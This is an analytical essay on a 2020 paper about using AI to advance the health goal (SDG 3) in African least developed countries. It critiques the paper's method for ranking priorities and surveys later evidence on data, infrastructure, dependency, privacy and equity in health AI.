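# Wakunuma, Jiya and Aliyu (2020) on AI and Health in Least Developed Countries

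## What the paper asks and how it proceeds

In *Socio-Ethical Implications of Using AI in Accelerating SDG3 in Least Developed Countries*, Wakunuma, Jiya and Aliyu (2020) ask what might go well and what might go wrong if some of the world's poorest countries used artificial intelligence (AI) to speed up progress towards good health and well-being, the third of the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals (SDG 3). The UN's 193 member states adopted the goals in September 2015 and aim to reach them by 2030.

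Kutoma Wakunuma, Tilimbe Jiya and Suleiman Aliyu published the ten-page article in Elsevier's *Journal of Responsible Technology*. It went online on 28 October 2020 and appeared in volume 4 that December. This account is based on the paper's abstract and on other sources about its tools and subject, not on its full text.

Wakunuma, Jiya and Aliyu ask which SDG the least developed countries prioritise and what "socio-ethical implications" would follow from using AI to pursue it. These are effects on people and society that raise moral questions, such as who benefits and who bears the risk. At least in the abstract, the authors assume rather than test that AI can help with health.

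A shortage of health workers helps explain the paper's premise. Sirmacek, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *The potential of artificial intelligence for achieving healthy and sustainable societies*, cite a World Health Organization projection that the world would be short of 18 million health workers by 2030, with low- and middle-income countries worst affected, and an estimate that poor health care or the lack of it causes 5.7 million deaths a year in those countries. Software that reads scans, sorts patients by urgency or estimates their risk of disease could let existing staff treat more people. Sirmacek, Gupta and colleagues note that most medical AI research up to 2022 went into automatic diagnosis from images and electronic health records, so Wakunuma, Jiya and Aliyu (2020) probably had roughly this kind of system in mind.

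### The goal and the countries

The 17 goals are divided into 169 more specific targets. The British government's data page for SDG 3, *Ensure healthy lives and promote well-being for all at all ages*, groups the health targets under five aims: improving reproductive, maternal and child health; ending epidemics of the major contagious diseases; reducing non-contagious disease; improving mental health; and reducing health risks from behaviour and the environment. Some targets are numerical, such as target 3.1, which is to reduce the global maternal mortality ratio to below 70 deaths per 100,000 live births by 2030. Target 3.2 is to end preventable deaths of newborns and children under five, with every country aiming for no more than 12 newborn deaths per 1,000 live births.

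SDG Action's *Good health and well-being*, a web page with figures from the UN's 2026 progress report, gives a maternal mortality ratio of 197 for 2023, almost three times the first of these targets. Deaths of children under five have roughly halved since 2000, to 37.4 per 1,000 live births in 2024. There were 1.3 million new HIV infections in 2024, almost the same as the year before. Skilled staff now attend 87% of births, close to the 90% benchmark for 2030.

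A least developed country (LDC) is one that the UN lists as having low income, weak human assets (roughly, poor health and schooling) and high economic vulnerability (exposure to shocks such as drought or a fall in export prices). The Development Assistance Committee (DAC) of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, includes the LDCs as a group on its own list of countries that can receive official development aid. Wakunuma and colleagues took the 32 African countries in that group as their sample. The paper's title refers to LDCs in general, but the sample excludes Bangladesh, Nepal and Haiti, which were also LDCs in 2020.

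The DAC list determines which countries are eligible for aid but does not cover what those countries want to do with it, so Wakunuma, Jiya and Aliyu used a tool from the accounting and consulting firm PwC for that.

### What the SDG selector measures

PwC built the SDG selector, a public web tool, for companies. PwC's brochure *Make an impact* (2017) introduces it with the question of which SDGs are relevant to "you and your business". *Aligning CSR Efforts with UN Sustainable Development Goals* (Gehl, 2017), a set of slides by a PwC manager, describes an interactive "app" that combines PwC's survey results, diagnostic tool and business guide. PwC's *SDG Reporting Challenge 2018* (2018) recommends the selector to companies that want to know the worst-performing SDGs in each country and the SDGs with the most opportunity and impact in each industry.

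The selector uses data from a larger product, the Global Goals Business Navigator. The Embedding Project, which keeps a library of sustainability resources, makes that link in its entry for PwC's *Working in an SDG economy* and calls the selector "high level". PwC's *Navigating the SDGs* explains that PwC started from a UN framework of 195 indicators, collected around 400 data points for each of 249 countries and regions, and used them to compare countries' performance on each goal. The results appear as world maps shaded from good performance to poor, with a separate shade for "no data". The Navigator then estimates which goals matter most to a company's own operations and to its suppliers, adjusts for the company's existing policies, and calculates how much money the company stands to lose if its host countries miss their goals.

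So the country part of the tool measures performance, and inferring a government's priorities from it requires an assumption. PwC made that assumption openly in its *SDG Reporting Challenge 2017* (2017), which sought to compare the priorities of businesses, citizens and governments in 14 countries. PwC read company reports to identify businesses' priorities and surveyed citizens about theirs. For governments, it instead took the goals on which a country performed worst, reasoning that these are the ones the government "will need to focus on".

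That is a sensible guess for a company trying to anticipate regulation, but it can give answers that few people in the country would recognise. The Netherlands scored worst on life on land, zero hunger and gender equality, while Dutch companies most often chose decent work, climate action and education. PwC read the mismatch as a failing of the companies. It could equally suggest that low scores don't indicate priorities, since it would be odd to conclude that hunger ranks near the top of the Dutch government's agenda.

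### From the most common goal to a priority

Put in order, the method goes like this:

1. Take the African LDCs on the DAC list, 32 countries.
2. Look up each country's goals in the SDG selector.
3. Find the goal that comes up most often, which is SDG 3.
4. Infer that health and well-being is a priority for these countries.
5. Apply a SWOT analysis to the use of AI for that goal.

The fourth step is the one to test. Wakunuma and colleagues write cautiously that the result is "suggesting" that health is a priority, but even this claim depends on how they counted in step three. Suppose three invented countries have the rankings below, which are also invented.

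| Invented country | Ranks first | Ranks second |
|---|---|---|
| A | Hunger (SDG 2) | Health (SDG 3) |
| B | Education (SDG 4) | Health (SDG 3) |
| C | Water (SDG 6) | Health (SDG 3) |

Health is the most common goal, appearing three times while each of the others appears once, but no country puts it first. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, health still leads by three points to two.

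The abstract leaves open whether the authors counted how often each goal appeared or how often it ranked first. It also doesn't give the number of countries, out of 32, that had SDG 3, so under either method a reader can't tell whether "most common" means nearly all of the countries or a small minority. If the authors counted first places, one of the 17 goals could lead outright with only three countries, though the real number may well be much higher.

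The method has a further problem that better counting would not fix. The UN's criteria for LDC status include human assets, which it measures partly with health figures such as child and maternal mortality. Countries with bad health figures are therefore more likely to be LDCs, so a tool that flags each country's worst-performing goals should often flag health in a group of LDCs. The first step of the method thus partly determines the result of the third.

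The finding is plausible and unsurprising as evidence of health needs in these countries, but it is weak evidence of what the 32 governments have chosen to put first, because no step in the chain of evidence records a government's choice. More direct sources existed. According to PwC, 65 national governments had submitted Voluntary National Reviews, their own accounts of progress on the goals, to the UN by 2017, and another 48 had signalled that they would do so in 2018. National development plans and health budgets would have been another check.

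The weak step probably does little damage to the rest of the paper. The ethical implications of health AI in, say, Malawi are the same whether health is the government's first concern or its third, so the SWOT analysis can stand without the ranking. The weak step does defeat the suggestion that these countries would want to spend on health AI before other things. In the invented example, country C puts water first, and PwC notes that water and sanitation are closely linked to health through waterborne disease, so country C might save more lives with wells than with diagnostic software. The paper's method doesn't require that comparison because it starts by fixing on SDG 3 and AI.

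### What a SWOT analysis can show

SWOT analysis, a method from business planning, sorts the considerations that bear on a project into strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. By convention, strengths and weaknesses are internal to the project, while opportunities and threats come from its surroundings. Wakunuma and colleagues used the method to bring out "some socio-ethical implications" of AI for the LDCs in their sample. They do not list those implications in the abstract, so evidence on matters such as data, infrastructure, dependency, privacy and equity has to come from other work.

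A SWOT analysis produces an organised list. This has some value, particularly on a subject where enthusiasts and critics tend to write separate papers, because the empty boxes prompt an analyst to look for drawbacks as well as benefits. But the method does not measure how many patients each entry affects or how likely it is, so counting entries cannot establish whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. A health ministry deciding whether to buy a system can use the list to identify what it needs to find out first.

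A later SWOT analysis on a neighbouring subject shows both the use of the method and the temptation to get more out of it than it holds. Mumuni, Hasford and colleagues, in *A SWOT analysis of artificial intelligence in diagnostic imaging*, looked at AI for X-rays, scans and similar images in low- and middle-income countries. Their main entries were these:

| Box | Entries |
|---|---|
| Strengths | More accurate diagnosis and monitoring; more efficient capture and analysis of images |
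| Weaknesses | Need for very large datasets; high initial and maintenance costs; too little technical expertise among staff |
| Opportunities | Wider access to imaging; better scanning protocols; "synthetic modality transfer", which means generating one type of scan from another |
| Threats | Bias in the training data; lack of regulation; professionals' fear of losing their jobs |

This is more specific than a SWOT analysis of AI for all of SDG 3 could easily be. Imaging is one branch of medicine with known equipment and staff, and a hospital manager could act on several of the entries. A single table for SDG 3 would have to cover midwifery, malaria and mental health together.

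Even so, the categories are not as firm as they look. The imaging analysis lists data twice, as a weakness because the systems need so much of it and as a threat because it may be biased. A shortage of local scans could be internal or external, depending on where one draws the line around the project. A lack of trained staff is an external threat to a foreign company selling the software but an internal weakness for the hospital. The sorting therefore depends on whose plan is being analysed, which is not obvious in a paper about 32 countries.

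Mumuni and colleagues argue for widespread use of AI in imaging. They conclude that successful integration could put low- and middle-income countries on the way to universal health coverage by 2030 or 2035. That conclusion depends mostly on the integration being successful, and their own table lists high costs and missing expertise as weaknesses. To support the recommendation, they would need to show, for instance, what a correctly read scan costs with and without the software, and how many patients could get treatment after diagnosis. Their narrative review doesn't supply those numbers. The same limit applies to any recommendation that rests on a SWOT analysis alone, including one about AI and SDG 3.

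### Counting targets instead

Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2019) took a different approach to the same broad question in *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*, assessing each of the goals' 169 targets. They used consensus-based expert elicitation, in which a group of specialists looks at the published evidence on each item and discusses it until they agree on an answer. For every target, they asked whether there was evidence that AI could help to reach it, and whether there was evidence that it could get in the way.

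In that preprint, they found that AI could help with 128 targets and hinder 58. Sirmacek and colleagues give slightly higher figures for the final version, published in *Nature Communications* in 2020: 134 targets that AI could enable and 59 that it could inhibit, or about 79% and 35% of the total. These add up to 193, which is 24 more than the total number of targets, so at least 24 must be in both groups. The preprint includes poverty as an example of this overlap. AI can find poor areas from satellite images, which helps to direct aid, but it can also raise the qualifications that jobs require, which shuts poor people out.

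Unlike a SWOT analysis, this design counts individual targets, so a critic can dispute the evidence for one target, and changing that verdict changes the total by one. It also covers every goal, so readers can compare health with the others. Sirmacek and colleagues report that the original study found AI could inhibit SDG 3 the least of all the goals and could advance several of its targets. Four of them also worked on that study, so their chapter is a restatement and not an independent check. Sirmacek and colleagues also warn that the way health systems use AI could widen inequalities between groups and between nations.

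The figure of 134 out of 169 counts the targets for which Vinuesa and colleagues found evidence of any helpful effect from AI, large or small. It is easy to misread as a measure of how much AI could do for the goals. They also say that finding no evidence for a target does not mean that AI has no effect on it. The count therefore gives almost as little information as a SWOT table about the size and likelihood of the effects.

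Vinuesa and colleagues also acknowledge the limits of the evidence. A significant share of the favourable studies were done in laboratories, on limited datasets or with prototypes. Researchers and companies have an interest in publishing positive results, and it may take longer studies to discover harms. A low count of harms under SDG 3, the health goal, could therefore mean that AI does little harm there, or that few researchers had followed patients for long enough to find out.

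The global count's most relevant caveat for the LDCs is geographic. Its literature search found only a handful of cases of AI being applied to SDG problems in countries without strong AI research, and its ten authors worked at institutions in Sweden, Germany, Spain, New Zealand and the United States. They worry that systems designed for technologically advanced settings could make problems worse in less wealthy nations, and they ask for projects that start from a deep understanding of the region instead of moving a finished product there. Wakunuma and colleagues chose the countries for which the global count had the least evidence. That is a good reason to write such a paper, but it also means that in 2020 they had little local evidence to put in the four boxes.

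## Data, infrastructure, dependency, privacy and equity in health AI

Researchers have since gathered some of the local evidence that was missing in 2020, though little of it comes from LDCs. The World Trade Organization (WTO, 2026) counts 43 LDCs after Laos left the UN's list on 24 November 2026. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, names Rwanda, Ethiopia, Tanzania, Guinea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo among the African LDCs. In *Integrating artificial intelligence into African health systems and emergency response*, Ndembi, Rammer and colleagues (2025) name six African countries with successful large-scale uses of health AI. Only Ethiopia is an LDC. The others are Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Ghana and South Africa, and results from such countries apply only partly to LDCs. Most of the LDC evidence comes from Rwanda, which is on the path to leaving the list and may be better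 prepared than most of the group.

These five issues were already familiar when Wakunuma and colleagues wrote. In *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020), Alami and colleagues pointed out that most health AI came from high-income countries and had little robust evaluation in poorer ones. *Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare in Africa* (2020), by Owoyemi and colleagues, reviewed the technology's prospects there.

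### Data

A machine-learning system learns from past cases, and a clinic that keeps its records on paper contributes no data. Townsend (2025), in *Governance-by-Design as an Enabler of AI in Digital Health*, argues that the datasets behind most health AI come from outside sub-Saharan Africa, and that within the region, poor people, rural people and women are the least represented in digital data. A model's training data may therefore include few patients like the one it is assessing. Paper records also cause errors when a model requires a medical history that has not been digitised.

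For *Nteasee* (2025), Asiedu, Kauer and colleagues interviewed 50 experts in health, policy and AI. They asked the clinicians about an imported diagnostic tool with three known limitations: it worked best with historical records, its developers had used images from a different device, and it performed worse for African Americans. Nine clinicians said the worse performance for African Americans would affect their decision most, because they thought their own patients were similar. Four chose the need for historical records. These numbers are small, and none of the experts lived in Rwanda, though some lived in other LDCs, such as Ethiopia and Tanzania.

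The best direct test in an LDC is more encouraging. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, worked with 101 community health workers in four districts of Rwanda. These workers give basic care and have limited clinical training. They recorded 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda, the national language, about typical patients, and nurses rejected 1,534 of them as incomplete, inaudible or badly structured. Local doctors, senior nurses and five large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, answered the remaining questions. Experts rated the answers to a random sample of 524 questions from 1 to 5 on each of 11 criteria, including understanding of the local context.

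All five LLMs scored higher than the clinicians. Google's Gemini-2 did best in English, with an average of 4.56, which was 0.83 points above the general practitioners. On the questions in Kinyarwanda, four of the models scored an average of 0.15 points lower but still outscored the clinicians. The fifth, Meditron-70B, produced unusable text.

Unrepresentative training data only slightly worsened the written advice from the larger general models, and developers have since released much more capable ones. But the study's design favoured the models. Nurses had already removed about a fifth of the questions and linguists had corrected the transcripts, whereas a tool in the field would receive the bad recordings too. The raters also seemed to favour long, structured answers over the clinicians' short ones, and nobody used the advice to treat patients.

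Written cases can also leave out important information. If a health worker doesn't notice that a feverish child has a stiff neck, the notes won't mention it, and a reviewer who reads only the notes may approve the wrong treatment. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026) describes a better-designed study in two outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria (not an LDC). Physicians independently assessed the same patients as the health workers, and the researchers compared the care plans with those assessments and with medical test results.

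The usual remedy is to collect local data. The Rwandan project paid nurses about $0.48 for each question they checked and linguists about $1.13 for each one they reviewed, or roughly $10,000 for the whole set, before the cost of phones, training, software and clinicians' answers. A health ministry could afford to build such a set for testing, even if it could never afford to train a large model. Ndembi and colleagues, led from the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), also include local testing in the nine-step ethical framework they propose for the continent. The framework runs from defining the health need, through data collection, testing and regulatory approval, to monitoring the system in use and recording what went wrong. Their article is an opinion piece and doesn't give a budget or name an authority to carry out each step.

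### Infrastructure

A health worker needs a charged phone, a signal and money for data to use an AI tool. If the tool recommends a referral, the patient also needs somewhere to go.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, publishes the standard figures on connectivity. According to ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025), 34% of people in the LDCs used the internet in 2025, and use was growing by 7.4% a year. At that rate the LDCs would take about 11 years to reach 74%, which ITU (2026) gives as the revised world average for 2025. Wang (2026), in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*, reports newer figures for low-income countries, a group that overlaps with the LDCs but isn't the same:

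| Measure, 2026 | Low-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| People using the internet | 32% | 93% |
| People aged 10 or over who own a mobile phone | 57% | over 95% |
| People living within 5G coverage | 4% | 86% |

A lack of 5G may not matter much for a tool that exchanges text, and 97% of the world's people live within range of at least a 3G signal. Scans are much larger files, so slow connections affect them more. Ndembi and colleagues report that Africa's average broadband speed in 2023 was 21 megabits per second, compared with 73 worldwide, and call low bandwidth a major barrier to cloud computing.

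A tool for health workers also needs far fewer phones than a tool for patients, but even those can be hard to supply. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, a study protocol, reports that 1,500 of them, or 2.5%, had the country's new decision-support app in December 2024. The protocol also describes the app as a fixed decision tree, so these workers did not yet have an LLM tool. Rutunda and colleagues had to give smartphones to everyone who took part in their study.

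Ethiopia, also an LDC, has more basic problems. Humeau (2025), in *AI in Ethiopia*, a report for the mobile industry association GSMA, lists unstable power, too little computing capacity, high import costs for hardware and a shortage of AI specialists, some of whom leave the country.

Such conditions can cause a tool that works well in the laboratory to fail in practice. Dele-Olowu, Baldeh and colleagues (2026), in *Health system readiness for digital point-of-care diagnostics for febrile illness across Africa*, reviewed 17 studies to find out why health systems keep some digital tests and abandon others. Several of the studies came from LDCs, including one of automatic malaria-test readers in 144 health facilities in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Others came from South Africa. Most of the devices were connected tests or record systems, with no AI as such. Health workers kept using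 a device when it fitted their routine, they trusted it, power and connections were reliable, someone paid for supplies, and someone acted on the data. Dele-Olowu and colleagues conclude that integration depends more on these conditions than on how well the test performs. This is their interpretation of the cases rather than a measured comparison, because they excluded purely quantitative studies and did not set out to measure effectiveness.

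Supervision may be the largest running cost. Rutunda and colleagues paid their expert raters $9.17 per assessment. They calculate that if each Rwandan health worker asked one question every working day, checking all the answers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of that rate. Generating the answers in Kinyarwanda, at their price of $0.0044 each, would cost about $66,000. They suggest automated checks, which would save most of the money but would also need validation.

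Humeau recommends designing for cheap phones and for text-message menus that work without internet access. This would widen access to advice, but not to anything that depends on images. The UN Technology Bank, which supports science and technology in the LDCs, takes a broader view in a policy brief introduced by its head, Deodat Maharaj. In *A Call to Turn Artificial Intelligence into a Development Asset*, Maharaj wants action on governance, infrastructure and skills at the same time. That fits the evidence that these conditions depend on one another, but it is also the most expensive approach for governments with very little money.

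### Dependency

Dependency here means that organisations abroad control the AI, data storage, funding or skills a health system relies on. Francisca Mutapi, a professor of global health at the University of Edinburgh, argues against this in a column for Semafor. She writes that Africa has some of the world's most diverse and least represented health data, but foreign companies own most of the equipment for storing and analysing it. Whoever stores and analyses the data is well placed to build the models, set the standards and earn the profits. African countries would then supply the raw material and buy back the product, much as they have done with minerals. According to Mutapi, the continent has less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity, and foreign facilities handle 70–90% of its cloud traffic.

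Those figures cover all kinds of traffic across the whole continent. They make it likely that health data will end up abroad, but they do not show that any company has trained a product on an LDC's patient records and sold it back. A documented case, with prices, would make the argument much stronger. The argument is also in some tension with the data problem, because a clinic with paper files has little data for anyone to extract. The risk will grow as clinics digitise, which is a reason to settle the terms of data sharing first.

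The case for foreign tools begins with the shortage of clinicians. In Rutunda and colleagues' study, an answer cost $5.43 from a general practitioner, $3.80 from a nurse, and about a third of a cent from an LLM. The researchers think they overpaid the clinicians, but even at a tenth of those fees the model would be roughly a hundred times cheaper. The clinicians were also simulating an advice line that did not exist, so for many health workers the alternative to a foreign model is no advice.

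Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, concludes that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centres" to benefit from AI. B360's *World Bank warns developing countries to embrace AI or be left behind* (2026) reports that Gill wants them to adapt cheaper tools to local conditions instead. Maharaj likewise favours transferring applications already proven elsewhere.

The Rwandan project is a small example of how dependency develops. For the first 2,784 questions, the team used software for translating between Kinyarwanda and English that belonged to Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan company. They then found that OpenAI's GPT-4o worked well enough and switched to it for the rest. The decision was reasonable for the project, but a local company gets less practice and income each time a project makes this choice.

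A ministry that rents a foreign model can replace it, provided it keeps its own records in a usable format and has local test questions for comparing the two. It could also run an open-weight model on its own servers. Two of the five models in Rwanda, DeepSeek R1 and Meditron-70B, have open weights, and they scored 4.16 and 3.99 in English, below the top models but above the clinicians. Switching is much harder if the foreign company also holds the only usable copy of the patient records. Mutapi's case for local control is therefore strongest for records and weakest for models.

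### Privacy

PATH, an international health organisation, is running a trial in Rwanda that illustrates the consent problem. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* describes an app that records the conversation between health worker and patient through the phone's microphone and transcribes it for an LLM. This should save the worker some typing and may preserve symptoms that written notes would omit. The app also records whatever else people say in the room, including information about relatives who have not consented.

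Proper consent is hard to obtain in that setting. A mother with a sick child may feel unable to refuse a recording by the only health worker nearby, even if the worker asks politely. She would also have to understand where the recording goes, who can read the transcript and whether anyone may later use it to train another product, a use that her consent to treatment doesn't cover.

Who runs a health AI project has some effect on people's privacy concerns. As well as interviewing experts, Asiedu and colleagues surveyed 672 members of the public in five African countries, of which only Rwanda is an LDC. They described a project that would collect people's data to develop health AI, and randomly told half the respondents that an international organisation ran it and half that a local one did. Privacy concerns were high or very high for 56% of the first group and 46% of the second. Ratings for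 exploitation and data colonialism did not differ significantly. A local name may reassure people without protecting them, since a local organisation can also store its data abroad.

Legal protection is the usual answer, and Ethiopia has recently adopted a Personal Data Protection Proclamation. Humeau treats it, together with the national AI strategy, as a sign of growing commitment to responsible AI. The law can help patients after a breach only if someone notices the breach, the regulator has staff who can inspect a hospital's systems, and the company responsible is within the regulator's reach. There is very little published evidence on these conditions in Ethiopia or the other LDCs, so the size of the gap between law and enforcement is unknown. A gap is likely because Ethiopia lacks the specialists who could audit a health AI system. Storing data abroad makes enforcement harder because,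 as Mutapi notes, it can put sensitive health information under another country's law.

Townsend regards data protection law as a partial solution and proposes "governance-by-design", which means writing the rules into the software, as India has begun to do. In the Rwandan case, for example, an app could block the upload of a recording until the patient had agreed, and delete the audio once the transcript was ready. This would reduce the need for inspectors, but somebody would still have to check that the code did what its makers promised. Code also cannot detect whether the patient felt free to refuse. Governance-by-design works best when health systems can exchange data in a common format, and Townsend describes fragmentation as an unresolved problem across the region.

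### Equity

Health AI first benefits the people its tools can reach. Wang reports that 82% of city dwellers worldwide use the internet, compared with 63% of people in rural areas, and 79% of men compared with 74% of women. Humeau warns that systems in Ethiopia that learn from mobile-phone data could leave out rural and marginalised people for this reason. Giving the tool to a health worker avoids part of the problem, because the patient then does not need a phone or the ability to read, but it favours villages whose health workers have smartphones.

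Which countries gain from health AI depends on who owns the technology and who writes the rules for it. According to eTrade for all, a development partnership, around 100 firms control most AI research, patents and computing power, and fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* compares countries' readiness for new technologies in skills, connectivity, research, industry and finance, and finds developed countries ahead in all five. Mazzi (2025), in *Evaluating the normative implications of national and international artificial intelligence policies*, examined ten AI policies for their bearing on SDG 3. Five came from international bodies and the others from Brazil, China, the EU, the UK and the US. Mazzi chose them partly for their influence, so the absence of an LDC government suggests that LDCs have little influence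 over AI policy. Health tools that LDCs import will probably have been built to rules written elsewhere.

In *Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people and their impact*, Palliyil, Cai and colleagues (2026) reviewed 131 studies and listed 342 uses of AI that individuals can choose for themselves, such as fitness apps and voice assistants. They linked 27.2% of the uses directly to health (SDG 3) and 1.2%, about four uses, to reducing inequalities (SDG 10). Industry and innovation (SDG 9) had the largest share, at 44.4%, although in their discussion they call health the most frequent.

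These percentages describe what researchers had written about by March 2024 and how Palliyil and colleagues, who ran their search that month, sorted it. The reviewers usually assigned a use to the most obviously related goal, so an app that helped poor patients would count under health and perhaps not under inequality. They also excluded systems that only a hospital or government can adopt, and these matter most in an LDC. The evidence of benefit is thin even for health, where they could score the impact of only 35 of the 93 uses, with an average of 1.14 on a scale from −3 to +3. The review supports the modest point that few studies of personal AI look at inequality directly.

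The public survey by Asiedu and colleagues gives a rare view of what potential users think of health AI. About three-quarters said they would likely trust a health intervention that used AI, and 98% expected some benefit for their country. The experts talked much more about mistrust. One public health researcher in Tanzania, an LDC, said people might suspect outsiders of trying to "continue to control us". Asiedu and colleagues conclude that policymakers should not assume the public shares the experts' worries about data colonialism.

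Their sample does not fully support that conclusion. Only 125 of the 672 respondents lived in Rwanda. The researchers ran the survey online and in English in November 2023, and accepted only adults who had finished secondary school, read complex English very well and already knew something about AI. People with these advantages are the most likely to gain from health AI, and most of the researchers worked for Google, which sells it. Even so, 66% of the respondents thought AI would empower high-income countries at Africa's expense, and 45% saw some connection between AI and colonialism. The public and the experts may disagree more about whether this danger is a reason to hold back than about the danger itself.

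The survey asked whether respondents would use a tool that was less accurate for some group of people, which is close to a choice health ministries will face. Of the respondents, 33% said yes, 31% said no and 35% said it would depend. In the Rwandan test, the models did slightly worse in Kinyarwanda than in English but still better than the clinicians. If a ministry rejected the models because of the gap between languages, Kinyarwanda speakers would get worse advice, judging by those scores.

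## How the paper has been cited and what its authors did next

The only confirmed citation of Wakunuma, Jiya and Aliyu (2020) is in *What We Know So Far*, a review of AI in African health care by Etori, Temesgen and Gini (2023), three computer scientists at the University of Minnesota. They note that health AI can be expensive and that most African countries would find it hard to fund. They cite the 2020 paper when they add that making AI models "sustainable in the long term is also an important consideration". Other works may also cite the paper, and one citation is not enough to judge its influence.

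They cite the paper as general background and don't discuss its finding about SDG 3 or mention its SWOT analysis. In their sentence, "sustainable" seems to mean that someone can keep a system running and funded after its launch. Wakunuma and colleagues use the word in their abstract only for sustainable development, so the citation doesn't show that they measured the running costs of health AI.

The review's own rules would have kept the 2020 paper out of its evidence. Etori and colleagues started with 30 journal papers, dropped those that offered only opinions, theories, surveys or datasets, and kept 12 that applied an algorithm to a disease. Only three of the 12 entries in their summary table name an LDC:

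| Subject | Country | Accuracy in the table |
|---|---|---|
| People at high risk of HIV | Uganda (with Kenya) | 78% |
| Malaria | Burkina Faso | 84% |
| Obstetric fistula, a childbirth injury | Tanzania | 86% |

These figures need some care, because the discussion describes the 78% as an improvement in efficiency and gives 99% for a malaria model listed at 75.1% in the table. The table also doesn't record cost or whether anyone still uses the model. The 12 studies, as summarised there, provide no evidence on long-term sustainability, which is the point for which the review cites Wakunuma and colleagues.

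*Towards a Healthier Future*, which Upreti, Singh and Nagpal wrote for a workshop in Pune in September 2023, closely resembles the 2020 abstract but doesn't include the 2020 paper among its 16 references. It aims to identify the goal that "gets selected in Least Developed Countries" and to highlight "some socio-ethical implications of using AI". The second phrase appears word for word in the 2020 abstract.

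Upreti and colleagues also change the finding. They write that health is a priority in India, which is not an LDC, and do not describe a sample of countries or a selection tool, so a reader could not tell from their paper that the claim came from 32 African countries.

### From side effects to local standards

Jiya had worked on the ethics of using AI for the SDGs before 2020, in a group that included Mark Ryan and Bernd Carsten Stahl. The table draws on two university repositories, NECTAR at Northampton and Lancashire Online Knowledge, and leaves out the 2020 paper.

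| Year | Work | Authors shared with the 2020 paper |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *Technofixing the Future* | Jiya |
| 2019 | *Stakeholder Engagement & Responsible Research & Innovation in promoting Sustainable Development* | Wakunuma, Jiya |
| 2020 | *The Ethical Balance of Using Smart Information Systems*, on the SDGs | Jiya |
| 2021 | *Reconceptualising responsible research and innovation from a Global South perspective* | Wakunuma, Jiya |
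| 2021 | *Organisational responses to the ethical issues of artificial intelligence* | Jiya |

A technofix is a technical remedy for a problem whose causes are largely social or political. The subtitle of *Technofixing the Future* uses a milder phrase, "ethical side effects", which implies that the remedy is still expected to work. Wakunuma and colleagues kept something of that outlook in 2020, when they assumed that AI could help with health and asked what other effects it might have. They also narrowed the subject to one goal instead of many and to a defined group of poor countries.

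The 2021 paper on the Global South makes a larger change. Responsible innovation means considering a technology's effects, together with the people it will affect, while its makers can still change the design. In *Responsible AI in Africa*, Eke, Wakunuma and Akintoye (2023) summarise the paper's argument that scholars developed this idea in the Global North with little thought for what it might mean elsewhere, and that it should include practices based on community initiatives, indigenous knowledge and cultural values.

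A SWOT analysis, by contrast, relies on a settled view of what counts as a benefit or a harm. If an app halved the length of a health worker's visits, a ministry would probably list that as a strength. Patients who valued the conversation might call it a weakness, and according to the 2021 argument, their view should help decide how to classify it.

But local knowledge is a better guide to some parts of a health tool than to others. It can show which words for a symptom the app must recognise and who in a household needs to hear the advice. It is a poor reason to change the malaria drug the app recommends, because that should be decided by clinical trials. Developers can't act on a call to include indigenous knowledge until they know which parts of the tool it should guide.

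Wakunuma's and Jiya's interests seem to have diverged after 2021. Jiya's other papers that year, including one on responsible data governance in projects, are about how organisations handle ethical problems. Wakunuma turned to African policy, writing *Responsible AI, SDGs, and AI Governance in Africa* (2022) with George Ogoh, Damian Eke and Simi Akintoye. Like the 2020 paper, it links AI to the development goals, but its title mentions governance instead of health. Asiedu and colleagues cite it in their study of African experts and the public.

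### Whose ethics

Eke, Wakunuma and Akintoye all worked at De Montfort University in Leicester when they edited *Responsible AI in Africa*. In their introduction they argue that people elsewhere have written the world's AI ethics without Africa in mind. Their main evidence is a 2019 review in which Anna Jobin and colleagues found 11 recurring principles, such as transparency, fairness and privacy, across 84 sets of guidelines. Eke and colleagues point out that none of the 84 was written in or for an African context. They call this omission "epistemic injustice", or treating people unfairly as sources of knowledge.

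The count is good evidence of who took part, but weaker evidence that the resulting principles are wrong for Africa, because people who were never consulted might still agree with them. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, helps to test this in her chapter of the book, which compares typical Western principles with the values of Masakhane, an African language technology project. Sustainability is on both lists, and solidarity in the Western documents has much in common with Ubuntu, an African philosophy that ties a person's humanity to their relations with others. "African-centricity" has no Western counterpart. Under Masakhane's unusually specific version of data sovereignty, Africans should decide which data represents their communities and keep ultimate ownership of it.

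The lists overlap a good deal, so more of the disagreement is over what the shared words mean. Ruttkamp-Bloem gives an example from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, where she chaired the group that wrote the first draft of its recommendation on AI ethics. The draft contained a value called "Living in harmony", meant to include ideas from Ubuntu, Buddhism and Taoism. After negotiations between governments, it became "Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". She accepts this as a solid compromise but thinks it lost a fair amount of cultural content.

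Such differences would likely matter in a clinic when it asks for consent. Under a rule centred on the individual, the clinic asks the patient whether an app may record a consultation. A more communal rule might also require it to ask the relatives whose illnesses come up, giving them a say that individual consent doesn't. But that rule could hurt a young woman who wants contraception and doesn't want her family to know. An appeal to community doesn't settle which rule is better, and the answer may differ between districts of the same country.

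Eke and colleagues write that African societies are not "monolithic" but share values that could shape how people build and govern AI. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology in Vienna, is more cautious in the foreword, where he writes that African ethics "is not one thing" and mentions an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 African languages. The shared values may be real but too general to base a consent form on, so a health ministry would have to ask its own patients.

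The 2020 paper's method looks awkward by the standard of the 2023 book. It relied on the OECD and PwC, and none of the steps in the abstract involves asking anyone in the 32 countries what they wanted from health AI.

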